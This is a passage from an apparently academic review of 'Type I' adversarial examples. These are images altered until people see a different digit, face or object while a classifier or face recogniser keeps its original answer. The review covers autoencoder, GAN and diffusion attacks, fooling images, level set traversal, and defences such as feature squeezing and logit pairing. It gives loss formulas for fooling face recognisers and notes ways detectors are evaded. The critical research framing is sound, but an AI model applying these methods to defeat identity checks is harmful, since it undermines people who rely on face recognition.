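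$$J_{\text{KL}} + J_2 + J_{\text{dec}}$$

The first term penalises latent distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. $J_2$ is the cross-entropy loss of $f_2$, and $J_{\text{dec}}$ penalises poor reconstruction.

This sum comes from a lower bound on the log-probability of an image together with its label:

$$\log p(x, y) \geq -\text{KL}[q(z) \,\|\, p(z)] + E[\log p(y|z)] + E[\log p(x|z)]$$

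The bound assumes that the label adds no information about the image once the latent vector $z$ is known, so $z$ must contain the label. Many conditional generators take the label as a separate input, but with those an attacker could not change a "4" into a "5" by moving $z$ alone.

The classifier $f_2$ is reliable only near latent vectors that real images produce. Elsewhere it might return "5" with high confidence for a vector that decodes to a smudge. In a second stage of training, Tang and colleagues therefore freeze the encoder and train a discriminator, $f_{\text{dis}}$, to give high values to latent vectors from real images and low values to random draws from the standard Gaussian. The discriminator helps because the vectors from real images leave gaps in that Gaussian, which make the two groups distinguishable.

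### The loss and its adaptive weight

The search starts from the latent vector of the original image, which has label $y$, and aims for a new label $y'$. It adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$J_{\text{SA}} = J_2(z, y') + \alpha\,(1 - f_{\text{dis}}(z)) + \gamma \|z\|_2 + k_t\, J_1(f_{\text{dec}}(z), y)$$

The first term makes $f_2$ output the new label. The next two, weighted 0.01 and 0.0001, keep $z$ near the latent vectors of real images. $J_1$ is low when the attacked model $f_1$ still gives the original answer. For a classifier, $J_1$ is the cross-entropy loss for the original label, and for a face recogniser, it is the distance between the two embeddings. Computing the gradient of $J_1$ requires white-box access to $f_1$.

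The first and last terms pull against each other. If the weight $k_t$ were high from the beginning, the easiest solution would be to leave the image almost as it was. Tang and colleagues start it at zero and update it after every step:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \eta\left(\beta J_1 - J_2 + \max\{J_1 - \hat{J}_1,\, 0\}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the speed of the update and $\hat{J}_1$ is the loss tolerated in the attacked model. For digits, $\hat{J}_1$ is 0.01, which corresponds to 99% confidence in the original label. They set $\beta$ to 0.001 and never let $k_t$ fall below zero. With these values, the weight can rise in practice only once $J_1$ exceeds $J_2$ by about 0.01. At the start, the image is plainly a "4", so $J_2$ is large, $J_1$ is close to zero and the weight stays at zero, which leaves the search free to draw a "5". As the "5" takes shape, $J_2$ falls and $J_1$ rises. Once $J_1$ passes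 $J_2$ by that margin, the weight grows and the search modifies the "5" to bring the model's answer back to "4".

The weight has a very low ceiling, 0.001 in the paper's text and 0.005 in its printed algorithm, while $J_2$ has a weight of 1. A weak pull can still win at this stage, because the gradient of cross-entropy fades as $f_2$ becomes confident of the new label. When the search ends, the decoder turns the final latent vector into the adversarial image. (The last line of the printed algorithm names the encoder, which must be a slip, since an encoder doesn't output images.)

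Tang and colleagues argue that the search is guaranteed to converge because the combined loss can't fall below zero. This guarantee is weak because the loss changes whenever $k_t$ does, and the search can converge to a point where the attack has failed.

### From a "4" to a "5"

The task was to turn each digit into the next one up while the attacked classifier kept giving the old label. That classifier was a small network with 128 hidden units and a test error of 2.73%. The autoencoder's own classifier had a lower error of 1.36%.

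Tang and colleagues describe in detail one run in which a "4" gradually becomes a "5". The attacked model's loss first rises because nothing restrains it, then falls once the adaptive weight increases. The model finally labels the "5" as a "4" with 99.41% confidence, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.006, within the tolerated 0.01. The discriminator's loss also rises during the transition because the latent vector has to cross a region with few real digits. For other digits, confidence in the original label also drops and then recovers.

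The evidence for digits is a set of example images like this one. The digits are easy to read, and detectors built for Type II attacks mostly classified such images as clean. However, the team used human annotators to count successes only for faces.

### Faces that change gender

For the face experiment, Tang and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, cropped to 64 by 64 pixels. They trained a new autoencoder on it, with a classifier that identified gender correctly 94.9% of the time. They attacked FaceNet, a face recogniser with 99.05% accuracy on a standard face-matching test. The attacked model was stronger than the attacker's classifier, whereas in the digit experiment it was weaker. They aimed to change a face's apparent gender while keeping its embedding within a distance of 1.00 from the original's, below FaceNet's cut-off of 1.242.

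The attack was tested on the first 1,000 images of the CelebA validation set. An attack succeeded if FaceNet's distance between the original and new faces stayed within the cut-off, the two faces differed in gender, and the new image was in fact a face. Thirty annotators judged the last two conditions. The average success rate was 69.8%.

Gender served as a proxy for identity because a synthetic face doesn't belong to anyone, so there is no correct name to check. The assumption is that a change of gender implies a change of person. This makes the count strict in one respect, because an attack that turned one man into a completely different man would count as a failure.

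In another respect the count is generous. Annotators can only judge the gender that a face appears to have, and longer hair, make-up and a softer jaw can change that while the person stays recognisable. A good recogniser should match a man to a photograph of himself in a wig, so FaceNet's answer would be right in such a case and the pair would not be an example of an attack. Tang and colleagues write that original and generated faces "could be regarded as different persons", which may well be true of most of them, but none of their three conditions required annotators to judge whether the two pictures show the same person. The 69.8% is best read as the rate at which the attack changed apparent gender without pushing the embedding past the cut-off. The rate for changes of identity could be higher or lower.

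The team also changed the gender of some faces without the $J_1$ term, to test the autoencoder before attacking FaceNet, but they don't report FaceNet distances for those pictures. If many of them were already within 1.242, the adaptive weight would have contributed little to the result.

### Searching without a judge

Tang and colleagues also tried a simpler attack on two ready-made generators. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones. This is their distance-based variant, which has no $f_2$. With $z$ as the original latent vector and $z'$ as the new one, it minimises

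$$L(z') = k\,J_1(G(z')) + \max\{\varepsilon - \|z' - z\|_2^2,\, 0\}$$

$G$ is the generator. Once the squared distance reaches $\varepsilon$, the second term is zero, so the search only has to preserve the model's answer.

The paper's digit experiment used AC-GAN with 128 latent numbers and a threshold of 0.1 to attack LeNet, an early convolutional classifier. It produced pairs of visibly different digits that LeNet puts in the same class. The face experiment used StyleGAN, which has 512 latent numbers and produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with a threshold of 0.35. In the six examples shown, the first and last faces look quite different, but FaceNet's distances between them were 0.678, 0.632, 0.763, 1.048, 0.645 and 1.045, all below 1.242.

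The attacker has less control over the realistic faces than over the digits. AC-GAN includes its own classifier, which the attacker can use to choose the new digit. StyleGAN has no equivalent, so Tang and colleagues could not choose what the face would turn into, for example whether it would change from male to female. They also reported no success rate, since they had only six examples and no annotators.

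The thresholds are hard to interpret. StyleGAN draws its latent vectors from a standard Gaussian, where the squared distance between two random vectors of 512 numbers averages 1,024, so a squared distance of 0.35 would be a tiny step. Perhaps the team averaged the squares instead of adding them, in which case the average for two random vectors would be 2. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* uses a more informative comparison for its own large image changes, the distance between ordinary photographs of the same ImageNet category. At every network layer measured, its altered images were substantially further from their references than those photographs were from each other. The StyleGAN attack needs a similar baseline to make its latent distance informative.

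### Making a generative model miss the change

Sun and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier attack, targeted a variational autoencoder's reconstructions instead of a classifier's labels. This matters partly for compression, because a system that stores images as latent vectors could receive noise and later return a clean picture.

With $e$ for the encoder, $d$ for the decoder and $x_{\text{ori}}$ for the original image, the version that searches over pixels minimises

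$$L_x = \|d(e(x)) - x_{\text{ori}}\| + \lambda \|x - x_{\text{ori}}\|$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The second is meant to drive the input away, but it does so only if $\lambda$ is negative. With a positive $\lambda$, both terms would favour an image close to the original. The other version searches over latent vectors and feeds the decoded image back into the autoencoder:

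$$L_z = \|d(e(d(z))) - d(e(x_{\text{ori}}))\| + \lambda \max\{\varepsilon - \|z - e(x_{\text{ori}})\|,\, 0\}$$

This one works as printed with a positive $\lambda$, since the second term is a penalty for staying too close.

Sun and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on CelebA. They measured changes as the root mean square difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column below gives the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error, which helps in judging how small a change in output is.

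| Images and search | Change in input | Change in output | Ordinary reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels | 0.611 | 0.059 | 0.099 |
| MNIST, latent vectors | 0.213 | 0.095 | 0.099 |
| SVHN, pixels | 0.270 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| SVHN, latent vectors | 0.247 | 0.042 | 0.036 |
| CelebA, pixels | 0.308 | 0.029 | 0.040 |

The pixel search changed inputs about ten times as much as outputs, and the outputs differed by less than the autoencoder's usual error. But the inputs it produced contained sharp random noise and were meaningless to look at. Searching over latent vectors avoids this noise but is less effective, since on MNIST the output changed almost half as much as the input.

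For CelebA, the reconstructions matched according to two face recognisers. The average FaceNet distance was 0.453, below the cut-off of 1.2, and the average InsightFace similarity was 0.878, above the 0.6 needed to count as the same person. Both figures measure only the outputs. Sun and colleagues call every attack successful because the input and output distances met their thresholds, a test that doesn't involve anyone judging what the inputs show.

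They also attacked StyleGAN by changing the intermediate vector that controls a face's style. During the search, an adaptive weight again let the face become a completely different one before bringing it back to something like the original. At the end, the average FaceNet distance was 0.332. The size of the input change is less certain, because the text gives deviations above 150% for the examples shown but reports an average of 0.188. The measure also divides each change by the original value, so a coordinate that started near zero can produce an enormous percentage. A style vector has no human label for the attack to change, so this is a Type I attack only under a definition based on distance.

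### Training a generator to do the attack

Both searches start afresh for every image. He, Wang and colleagues, in *Type-I Generative Adversarial Attack* (2022), instead trained a network once to turn images of one class into images of the next, for instance dogs into cats. An encoder compresses the original, random noise is mixed into the compressed version, and a decoder produces the new image. Without the added noise, the pictures fooled the classifier but looked poor. A discriminator pushes the results towards real images of the new class, while another term keeps the attacked model's response the same:

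$$L = L_{\text{GAN}} + g \, \|f_e(x) - f_e(x')\|_2$$

Here $f_e$ is the activity of chosen layers inside the attacked model, and the weight $g$ is 0.8 or 1 depending on the dataset. After training, the method took 8.37 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 506.58 seconds for the supervised autoencoder.

He and colleagues define the success rate as the share of generated images that the attacked model assigns to the original class. Nothing in this figure tests whether the image has changed. An "attack" that returned every photograph untouched would score the model's ordinary accuracy, which the first column of figures gives for ImageNet:

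| Attacked model | Untouched photographs | He and colleagues | Supervised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.0% | 75.2% | 73.2% |
| InceptionV3 | 78.8% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| ResNet101 | 80.9% | 76.8% | 72.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 77.5% | 75.3% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 85.0% | 76.2% | 74.7% |

High scores are therefore impressive only if people would give the pictures the new label. People seem likely to do so for the published examples, but He and colleagues report no human check of the 1,000 images used for each score.

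The same doubt affects their most interesting result, on black-box attacks. Images made with ResNet50 kept the original label on four other models between 69.3% and 71.2% of the time. Images from the supervised autoencoder did so 55.3% of the time on the closely related ResNet101, but at most 12.3% of the time on the other three. He and colleagues attribute the high rates to the term that matches inner activity. When they replaced it with a term that matched only the label, the rate on InceptionV3 fell from 70.5% to 3.2%. One explanation is that different networks are insensitive to similar features, so a change that doesn't affect one network's answer won't affect the others' either. A less interesting one is that matching the activity of early layers, which still contain much of the picture, leaves traces of the original object in the new image, and all five models are responding to those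 traces. Showing the images to people without telling them the original class would help to distinguish these explanations.

He and colleagues also say that their images can serve as Type II examples, because they differ imperceptibly from pictures of the new class. It isn't clear how, since in their formula the generator receives only the original image and random noise. If the claim is right, though, a "dog" turned into a "cat" may be close to an ordinary cat picture with faint adversarial noise added. The pair would still fit the Type I definition, but the model's mistake would come from its sensitivity to the noise, and we would learn little from it about which features of cats the model ignores.

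On CelebA, their generator changed a face's gender while FaceNet still matched it to the original in 71.2% of cases, compared with 69.3% for the supervised autoencoder. Without the gender requirement, it reached 85.6%, compared with 69.3% for StyleGAN, which sometimes produced pictures that weren't faces. These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier 69.8%, which depended on thirty annotators. The FaceNet cut-off may also differ, because He and colleagues give 1.06 as an example.

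### Diffusion models and newer face recognisers

The diffusion-based method most similar to these attacks comes from privacy research. *Diff-Privacy* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to make a realistic face that people can't identify but a recogniser still matches to the original person. It uses Stable Diffusion, which builds an image over 1,000 denoising steps. Early steps set the layout, middle ones the structure and late ones the texture. The method learns a separate description of the original photograph for each block of 100 steps, so it can use the description early to keep a face-like layout and drop it later so that the appearance can change.

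To control identity, *Diff-Privacy* estimates the finished image at each guided step, runs a face recogniser on the estimate and uses the gradient to correct the next step. This correction serves the same purpose as $J_1$ in the 2018 attack. The owner can recover the original image with a stored key. The method's aim fits the Type I definition more directly than the gender experiment did, because it is to change the person shown.

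Changing a face substantially while keeping the machine's match is difficult, because identity depends on appearance. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), which has the same aim, criticises two earlier methods for changing the face too little. The faces these methods produced looked natural, but people might still recognise the original person.

Much of the recent work with diffusion models does the opposite, changing the model's answer while preserving the identity of the person or object shown. *Flux-Guard* (2026) aims to alter a photograph so that it still looks like its owner to people, but a face recogniser matches it to someone else. Wang and Lu (2025) pursue the same goal in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Identity Manipulation for Facial Privacy Protection* and report success against two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun. Both are Type II attacks. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*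 (2025) creates an entirely new image of the same object that the classifier gets wrong. This is also a Type II attack because the true label stays the same, even though the pixels change a great deal.

Attacks that impersonate a chosen target are relevant here because whether an example is Type I or Type II depends on which two images are compared. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, start with a photograph of one person and use Stable Diffusion to move its embedding towards that of another. The result is a Type II example when compared with the starting photograph, but it meets the Type I definition when compared with the target's photograph, since the recogniser identifies both as the target although people should see two different people. They adjust a small set of added weights in the diffusion model, using gradients from three recognisers, and then test the image on a fourth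 that they treat as a black box. The average success rate was 84.86% across recognisers including FaceNet, IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace, and 95.03% on MobileFace.

That is higher than the 69.8% of 2018, but the difference doesn't show a trend because the tasks differ. Ahmadieh and Karimian had to keep the face and change the match, the reverse of Tang and colleagues' task. They checked appearance with automatic measures of image quality and similarity, not human judgements.

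The recognisers have changed as well. ArcFace, a standard newer model, places embeddings on a sphere and is trained to keep a minimum angle, or margin, between different people. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes two successors. MagFace also uses the embedding's length to assess image quality, and AdaFace adjusts the margin to each image's quality. A wider margin should make it harder to change the person without changing the match, as He and colleagues argue for classifiers in general. None of the success rates above comes from a test of this on ArcFace, MagFace or AdaFace in which people judged identity.

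The results of any such test would depend heavily on the cut-off. Operators usually choose it by the false acceptance rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) reports one set of attacks in which the highest match rate for ArcFace was 31.6% at a false acceptance rate of one in 1,000. At one in 100,000, the same attack matched 4.3% of the time. Ahmadieh and Karimian measured their 84.86% at one in 100, so a system with a stricter cut-off could reject many of the faces they count as successes.

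## Experiments that turn an image into noise

An attacker who doesn't need the new input to be recognizable can adjust the pixels directly, without a generator to keep the image natural. This usually produces an image that the model labels confidently but people can't identify.

### Fooling images

The first experiments of this kind did not start from an original image. Besides the digits, Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, and called the results fooling images. When they mutated each pixel separately, the median confidence across classes was only 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although confidence reached at least 99% for 45 classes. In a second version, they evolved small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence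 was 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs that AlexNet labels correctly (86.7%).

These patterns often contain some features of the class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such features are enough because a classifier only learns to tell classes apart. It divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that contains images of starfish. An image deep inside that region can be labeled a starfish with high confidence even if it looks nothing like one.

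They also tried a method that didn't use an evolutionary algorithm. Starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, they followed the gradient that raises one class's probability until the network was 99.99% confident in that class. The resulting pictures were mostly unrecognisable. The attack by Nie and colleagues is similar but starts from a photograph of the class.

### Reversing the gradient step

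Nie and colleagues take the gradient-sign step of the standard attack and reverse it, so that the loss for the original label $y$ falls:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x_n, y)\right)$$

A momentum variant replaces the current gradient with a running total of past ones:

$$g_{n+1} = \mu\, g_n + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_n, y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_n, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{n+1})$$

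The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much earlier gradients contribute. Two other variants drop the sign function and scale the gradient or the running total to length 1, so that pixels with larger gradients change more.

The stated problem requires the new image to be at least a distance $\delta$ from the original, but no term in these formulas pushes it away. The image moves because the steps have a fixed size. Even when the network is almost certain of the label and the gradient is tiny, the sign function changes nearly every pixel by $\alpha$. With $N$ steps of size $\delta/N$, a pixel changes by the full $\delta$ only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign keeps switching, the pixel ends up near its original value. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the required distance. Their alternative is to continue until the largest change to any pixel reaches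 $\delta$, which is also a weak condition because a single pixel can satisfy it.

They tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that four networks all labelled correctly: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and ResNet-152. With 250 steps and a decay factor of 0.8, all four variants succeeded nearly 100% of the time at a perturbation size of 16 out of 255, but the object is still recognisable at that size. The results at size 80, where the pictures look like noise, are more informative. This table gives them for images made with Inception v3:

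| Variant | Inception v3 keeps the label | Highest rate on the other three networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign step | 80.6% | 0% |
| Scaled gradient | 64.8% | 0.9% |
| Sign step with momentum | 91.7% | 0% |
| Scaled gradient with momentum | 87.0% | 0.7% |

Nie and colleagues attribute the lower success at large sizes to images drifting across the network's decision boundary. The search settings also affect the success rate. With a decay factor of 1.0, both momentum variants reached 99% at the same size. With 400 steps instead of 250, the plain sign step reached about 97%, compared with 92% for its momentum version. So the failures in the table probably come from an incomplete search, and for nearly every photograph there may be a noise image of this size that Inception v3 confidently gives the same label.

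The paper contains two apparent inconsistencies. In its comparison of the networks, fifteen of the sixteen white-box rates equal a whole number of images out of 108, to the nearest tenth of a percent, so this comparison may have used far fewer than 1,000 photographs. The paper also reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of how closely two images match, of 6.0 to 7.3 decibels, but this ratio can't fall below about 10 if no pixel changes by more than 80 levels. Either the changes were larger than stated or the team calculated the ratio on another scale.

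These automatic measures are also the paper's only test of whether the picture has become unrecognisable. Nie and colleagues write that people can hardly classify the images, but they didn't test this with human participants.

The type of example in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, by Nie and colleagues, is older than the title implies. Nguyen and colleagues made noise images that models classified with high confidence in 2014, and Tang and colleagues defined Type I attacks in 2018, but the paper cites neither. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, writes that Nie and colleagues independently arrived at essentially the same formulation as one of his earlier papers.

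After each step, Borji's version checks the image's $\ell_2$ distance from the original and, if the image is too close, moves it directly away from the original to the required distance. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacked networks still gave the original label with almost 100% confidence when the change was as large as the image content. The attack can therefore succeed while meeting the distance condition, even though the method of Nie and colleagues doesn't enforce it.

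### Why the noise rarely works on a second network

In every combination that Nie and colleagues tested at size 80, a second network gave the original label at most 3.8% of the time. They contrast this with standard adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one they were made for. But transfer is harder for Type I noise, because the second network must pick one particular label out of 1,000 for a picture that no longer seems to show it. Any wrong answer from the second network counts as transfer for an untargeted Type II attack.

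Fooling images made for one network sometimes fool another. Nguyen and colleagues took patterned images evolved for one AlexNet and gave them to another that differed only in its random starting weights. The second network assigned the same label 64% of the time. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, the rate was 17% to 21%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. High confidence rarely transferred, even between networks with identical architectures, where both gave the same label at least 99% confidence for only about 6% of the images.

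The difference probably arises because several networks learn to associate orange and blue with starfish, so a pattern with those colours can work on all of them. Gradient noise consists of thousands of small adjustments fitted to one network's weights, and these have little effect on a network with different weights. This explanation would also fit the much higher rates, around 70%, that He and colleagues reported for natural-looking images, which may have kept traces of the original object.

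Borji measured transfer on three datasets. The second network kept the original label for about 97% of MNIST images, 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of ImageNet images. On ImageNet, where he tested ResNet-152 and VGG-16 on photographs from ten classes, the rate fell to zero as the changes grew. He concludes that transfer declines as the task becomes more complex. The three tests also differ in image size, network and amount of change, so they don't isolate complexity as the cause. He attributes the MNIST result to the altered images preserving structure that defines the class. If so, some of the digits may still be readable.

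A control experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this concern. For each attacked image, Borji also added random noise of the same $\ell_2$ size to the original. At the largest size, an independently trained network recognised 48.5% of the attacked images but only about 15% of the randomly noisy ones. The attack therefore damages the object less than random noise does, and the attacked network's answers may stay the same partly because some of the object remains.

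Borji uses the independent network as a stand-in for a human observer, so a low score counts both as poor transfer and as a sign that the picture is unrecognisable. But the network could fail on an image that people recognise easily, since networks often misclassify images with noise they haven't trained on. Human labels are needed to distinguish poor transfer from an unrecognisable picture.

### From one photograph to another without losing the label

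Adjusting pixels directly can produce a recognisable picture instead of noise if the attacker supplies a target image. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called Level Set Traversal, which gradually changes a source image, such as a goose, towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network keeps answering "goose". The method stays close to a level set, which is a set of images for which the network has the same confidence in "goose".

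Let $x$ be the current image, $x_t$ the target and $g$ the gradient of the loss for the source label. The direct route to the target is $\Delta = x_t - x$. The algorithm removes the part of $\Delta$ that lies along $g$, since only that part changes the confidence over a very short step. It then moves a small fraction $\eta$ of the way along what remains:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\left(\Delta - \frac{g \cdot \Delta}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right) - \mathrm{clip}(\epsilon g, -\epsilon, \epsilon)$$

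The last term is a small move against $g$, which corrects for the curvature of the level set by restoring any confidence lost in the step. Clipping limits this move to $\epsilon$ per pixel. The algorithm stops if the confidence falls more than 0.2 below that of the source image.

For ImageNet, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran 400 steps with $\eta$ at 0.01 and $\epsilon$ at 0.002. They used about 1,000 source images, each with five randomly chosen targets from other classes. For a normally trained ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root mean square of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two grey levels out of 255. Most of that gap would probably have closed with more steps. Closing 1% of the remaining distance at each step would still leave $0.99^{400}$, or 1.8%, of the original difference. Avoiding the gradient direction therefore added almost nothing to the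 gap. The correction was essential, though, because without it the final difference was 0.093, more than ten times as large.

The true label is hardly in doubt even without human annotators, because a terrier photograph altered by two grey levels still shows a terrier. The altered photograph is therefore also an ordinary Type II example when compared with the original, but the method adds the connection back to the goose.

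Balasubramanian and colleagues tested that connection by blending the source and the final image in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between them. ResNet-50's average confidence in the source label along such lines was 0.96. For comparison, they used a standard targeted attack to alter an image of another class until the network classified it as a goose, then blended it with a real goose image. Confidence was high at both ends, but across 1,000 pairs the median fell almost to zero in between. Two inputs can therefore share a label without a straight path of high confidence between them, whereas Level Set Traversal finds inputs that have such a path.

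A set is star-like if it has a central point that can be joined to every other point by a straight line that stays inside the set. Balasubramanian and colleagues say that part of the region where the network confidently answers "goose" is star-like, with the goose photograph at the centre and an arm reaching towards each target. They suggest that there could be as many arms as there are images of other classes. They tested only five targets per source image, but chose them at random, so there is no obvious reason why other targets would lack an arm. If they are right, training a network to separate geese from terriers would remove only a few arms.

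The arms seem to be narrow. Confidence falls quickly if one continues even slightly past the final image along the same line. The team also sampled triangles with the source image at one corner and two final images at the others. Here AT stands for adversarial training, in which a network trains on Type II examples, and DeiT-S is a transformer that classifies images:

| Network | Confidence in source image | Difference from target | Average confidence on lines | Average confidence in triangles |
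|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, AT | 0.88 | 0.029 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.85 | 0.011 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, AT | 0.76 | 0.046 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to large changes. The triangle results for ResNet-50 support this, although the comparison is slightly unfair. The adversarially trained network's final images stopped further from their targets, and confidence stays higher when images change less, but that difference explains only part of the gap. When the team stopped the normal ResNet-50 after 200 steps, at a difference of 0.052, its average confidence in the triangles was 0.70, still well below the adversarially trained network's 0.83. The transformer's average confidence in the triangles, by contrast, was lower after adversarial training, and its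 final images contained visible traces of the source.

### Vision-language models

Recent work has extended fooling images to encoders, networks that turn images into embeddings for other systems to search or compare. OpenCLIP, for example, places images and captions in the same space, so a photograph lies close to its description. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) start with a white canvas, change one colour value of one random pixel, and keep the change only if the embedding moves closer to that of a chosen caption. The method needs the similarity score but not the model's weights.

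After 50,000 attempts per caption, about 0.3% of the values had changed, and the pictures usually looked like blank canvases with a few coloured dots. Given 1,000 captions of the form "a photo of a ...", OpenCLIP ranked the chosen caption first for 94.1% of these pictures. The pictures' average similarity to their captions was 0.331, higher than the 0.267 for real photographs of the same classes. DINOv3, which learns from images without captions, had the same weakness and ranked the chosen class first 85.8% of the time. Pictures made for one encoder transferred poorly to the other.

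These pictures have no original, but one can still blend each with a real photograph of its class, as in the test of Level Set Traversal. Gupta and colleagues found that the similarity often dropped sharply in the blends and recovered only near the photograph. They infer that the dots and the real object reach the same embedding by different routes. Encoders may still have the long confident paths found in classifiers, since Gupta and colleagues' search did not try to follow one.

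For models that answer questions about a picture, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) proposes a measure that does start from an original. Software finds the region that the question $q$ asks about and blurs it, turning the image $x$ into $x_\sigma$. The measure compares the model's probabilities for its next word before and after:

$$\mathrm{VSI}(x, q; f) = \mathrm{KL}\left(f(\cdot \mid x, q) \,\|\, f(\cdot \mid x_\sigma, q)\right)$$

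KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A value near zero means that blurring the relevant part of the picture barely changed the model's output. This can reveal a Type I failure only if the blur removes what the question asks about. If the question is what colour a red bus is, the bus is still red after blurring, so the model is right to give the same answer.

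## Experiments on detection and retraining

A defence can detect and reject altered inputs, or it can change the model to handle them correctly. Most defences target Type II attacks. Tang and colleagues argue that Type II attacks exploit unnecessary features, while Type I attacks exploit missing ones. If they are right, defences against Type II attacks shouldn't do much against Type I attacks. Tang and colleagues tested this prediction with one detector and two kinds of retraining. The results fit the prediction, and they took this as evidence that the two attacks have different causes, but some of the results have simpler explanations.

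### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing compares the model's output for an input with its output for a simplified copy. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which introduced the method, starts from the observation that inputs often contain more detail than necessary, which gives attackers room to work. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) explains why it combines two simplifications. Reducing the number of colour or grey levels removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few pixels. An ordinary image should get nearly the same output before and after. The output for a Type II example often changes, because the simplification removes the noise that caused the wrong answer. With $F$ for the simplification and $D$ for a distance between outputs, the detector rejects $x$ if

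$$D\big(f(x), f(F(x))\big) \geq \zeta$$

Tang and colleagues applied this to 500 MNIST test digits and to Type I and Type II examples made from them. They reduced the images to pure black and white, smoothed them over 2-by-2 blocks, and tried three values of the threshold $\zeta$. The table shows the share of images that the detector flagged:

| Images | $\zeta$ = 0.251 | $\zeta$ = 0.609 | $\zeta$ = 0.935 |
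|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 23.4% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| Type I (supervised autoencoder) | 30.6% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| Type II, gradient-sign step | 87.0% | 77.6% | 72.6% |
| Type II, three stronger attacks | 99.8% | 97.4–98.0% | 84.2–90.2% |

Tang and colleagues see no significant difference between clean and Type I digits, but there probably is one at the lowest threshold. A gap of seven points between two groups of 500 would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The difference has little practical value, though, because at that threshold the detector also rejects almost a quarter of clean digits.

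The results for FaceNet were even clearer. With a 3-by-3 smoothing filter, the detector flagged 48.7% of Type II faces and none of the clean or Type I faces. With a 5-by-5 filter, it flagged 97.1% of Type II faces, 6.4% of clean faces and 3.2% of Type I faces. It may have flagged fewer Type I faces than clean ones because images generated by an autoencoder tend to be smooth already.

It makes sense that the detector misses natural-looking Type I examples. If a "4" has become a clean "5", the simplified copy still shows a "5", and the classifier can still answer "4" for both. The detector therefore separates noisy images from noise-free ones, rather than Type II from Type I. It might also miss a Type II example without noise, such as a newly generated picture of the same object, and catch a Type I image that looks like static. Tang and colleagues tested neither, so their result may reflect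 how they made the images more than why the classifier fails.

The high detection rates for Type II examples also depend on the attacker ignoring the detector. *Feature Squeezing* limits its claims to such attackers. *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes Type II examples built so that the model gives them the same label with and without squeezing, and *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks get past the detector when run at stronger settings. Natural-looking Type I examples get past it without any such adjustment.

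### Adversarial logit pairing

Logits are another name for a classifier's scores. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposes training on Type II examples with an added penalty for giving an original image and its altered version different logits:

$$J_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\, L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

$J_{\text{adv}}$ is the usual loss for training on adversarial examples, $L$ measures the difference between the two sets of logits, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is reasonable if both images show the same thing. But in a Type I pair, one image shows a "4" and the other a "5", so their logits should differ. The penalty would train the network to miss the change.

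Tang and colleagues retrained LeNet with logit pairing and report 98.5% accuracy on Type II examples and 14.2% on Type I examples. They don't make clear whether the second figure comes from a network trained on Type I or Type II pairs. If they used Type I pairs, the low score is unsurprising, since the penalty discouraged the right answer. If they used Type II pairs, the score suggests that training LeNet to ignore noise did not make it respond to the strokes it had been missing.

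The 98.5% probably overstates how well the retraining works, because Tang and colleagues made the test examples by attacking LeNet before the retraining, while an attacker would target the retrained network. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a logit-paired network directly, aiming for a particular wrong label each time, and the network classified only 0.6% of the images correctly. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) found that logit pairing may provide some real robustness, but much less than its inventors claimed, and warned that the measured robustness depends heavily on the attack's settings.

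### Retraining FaceNet

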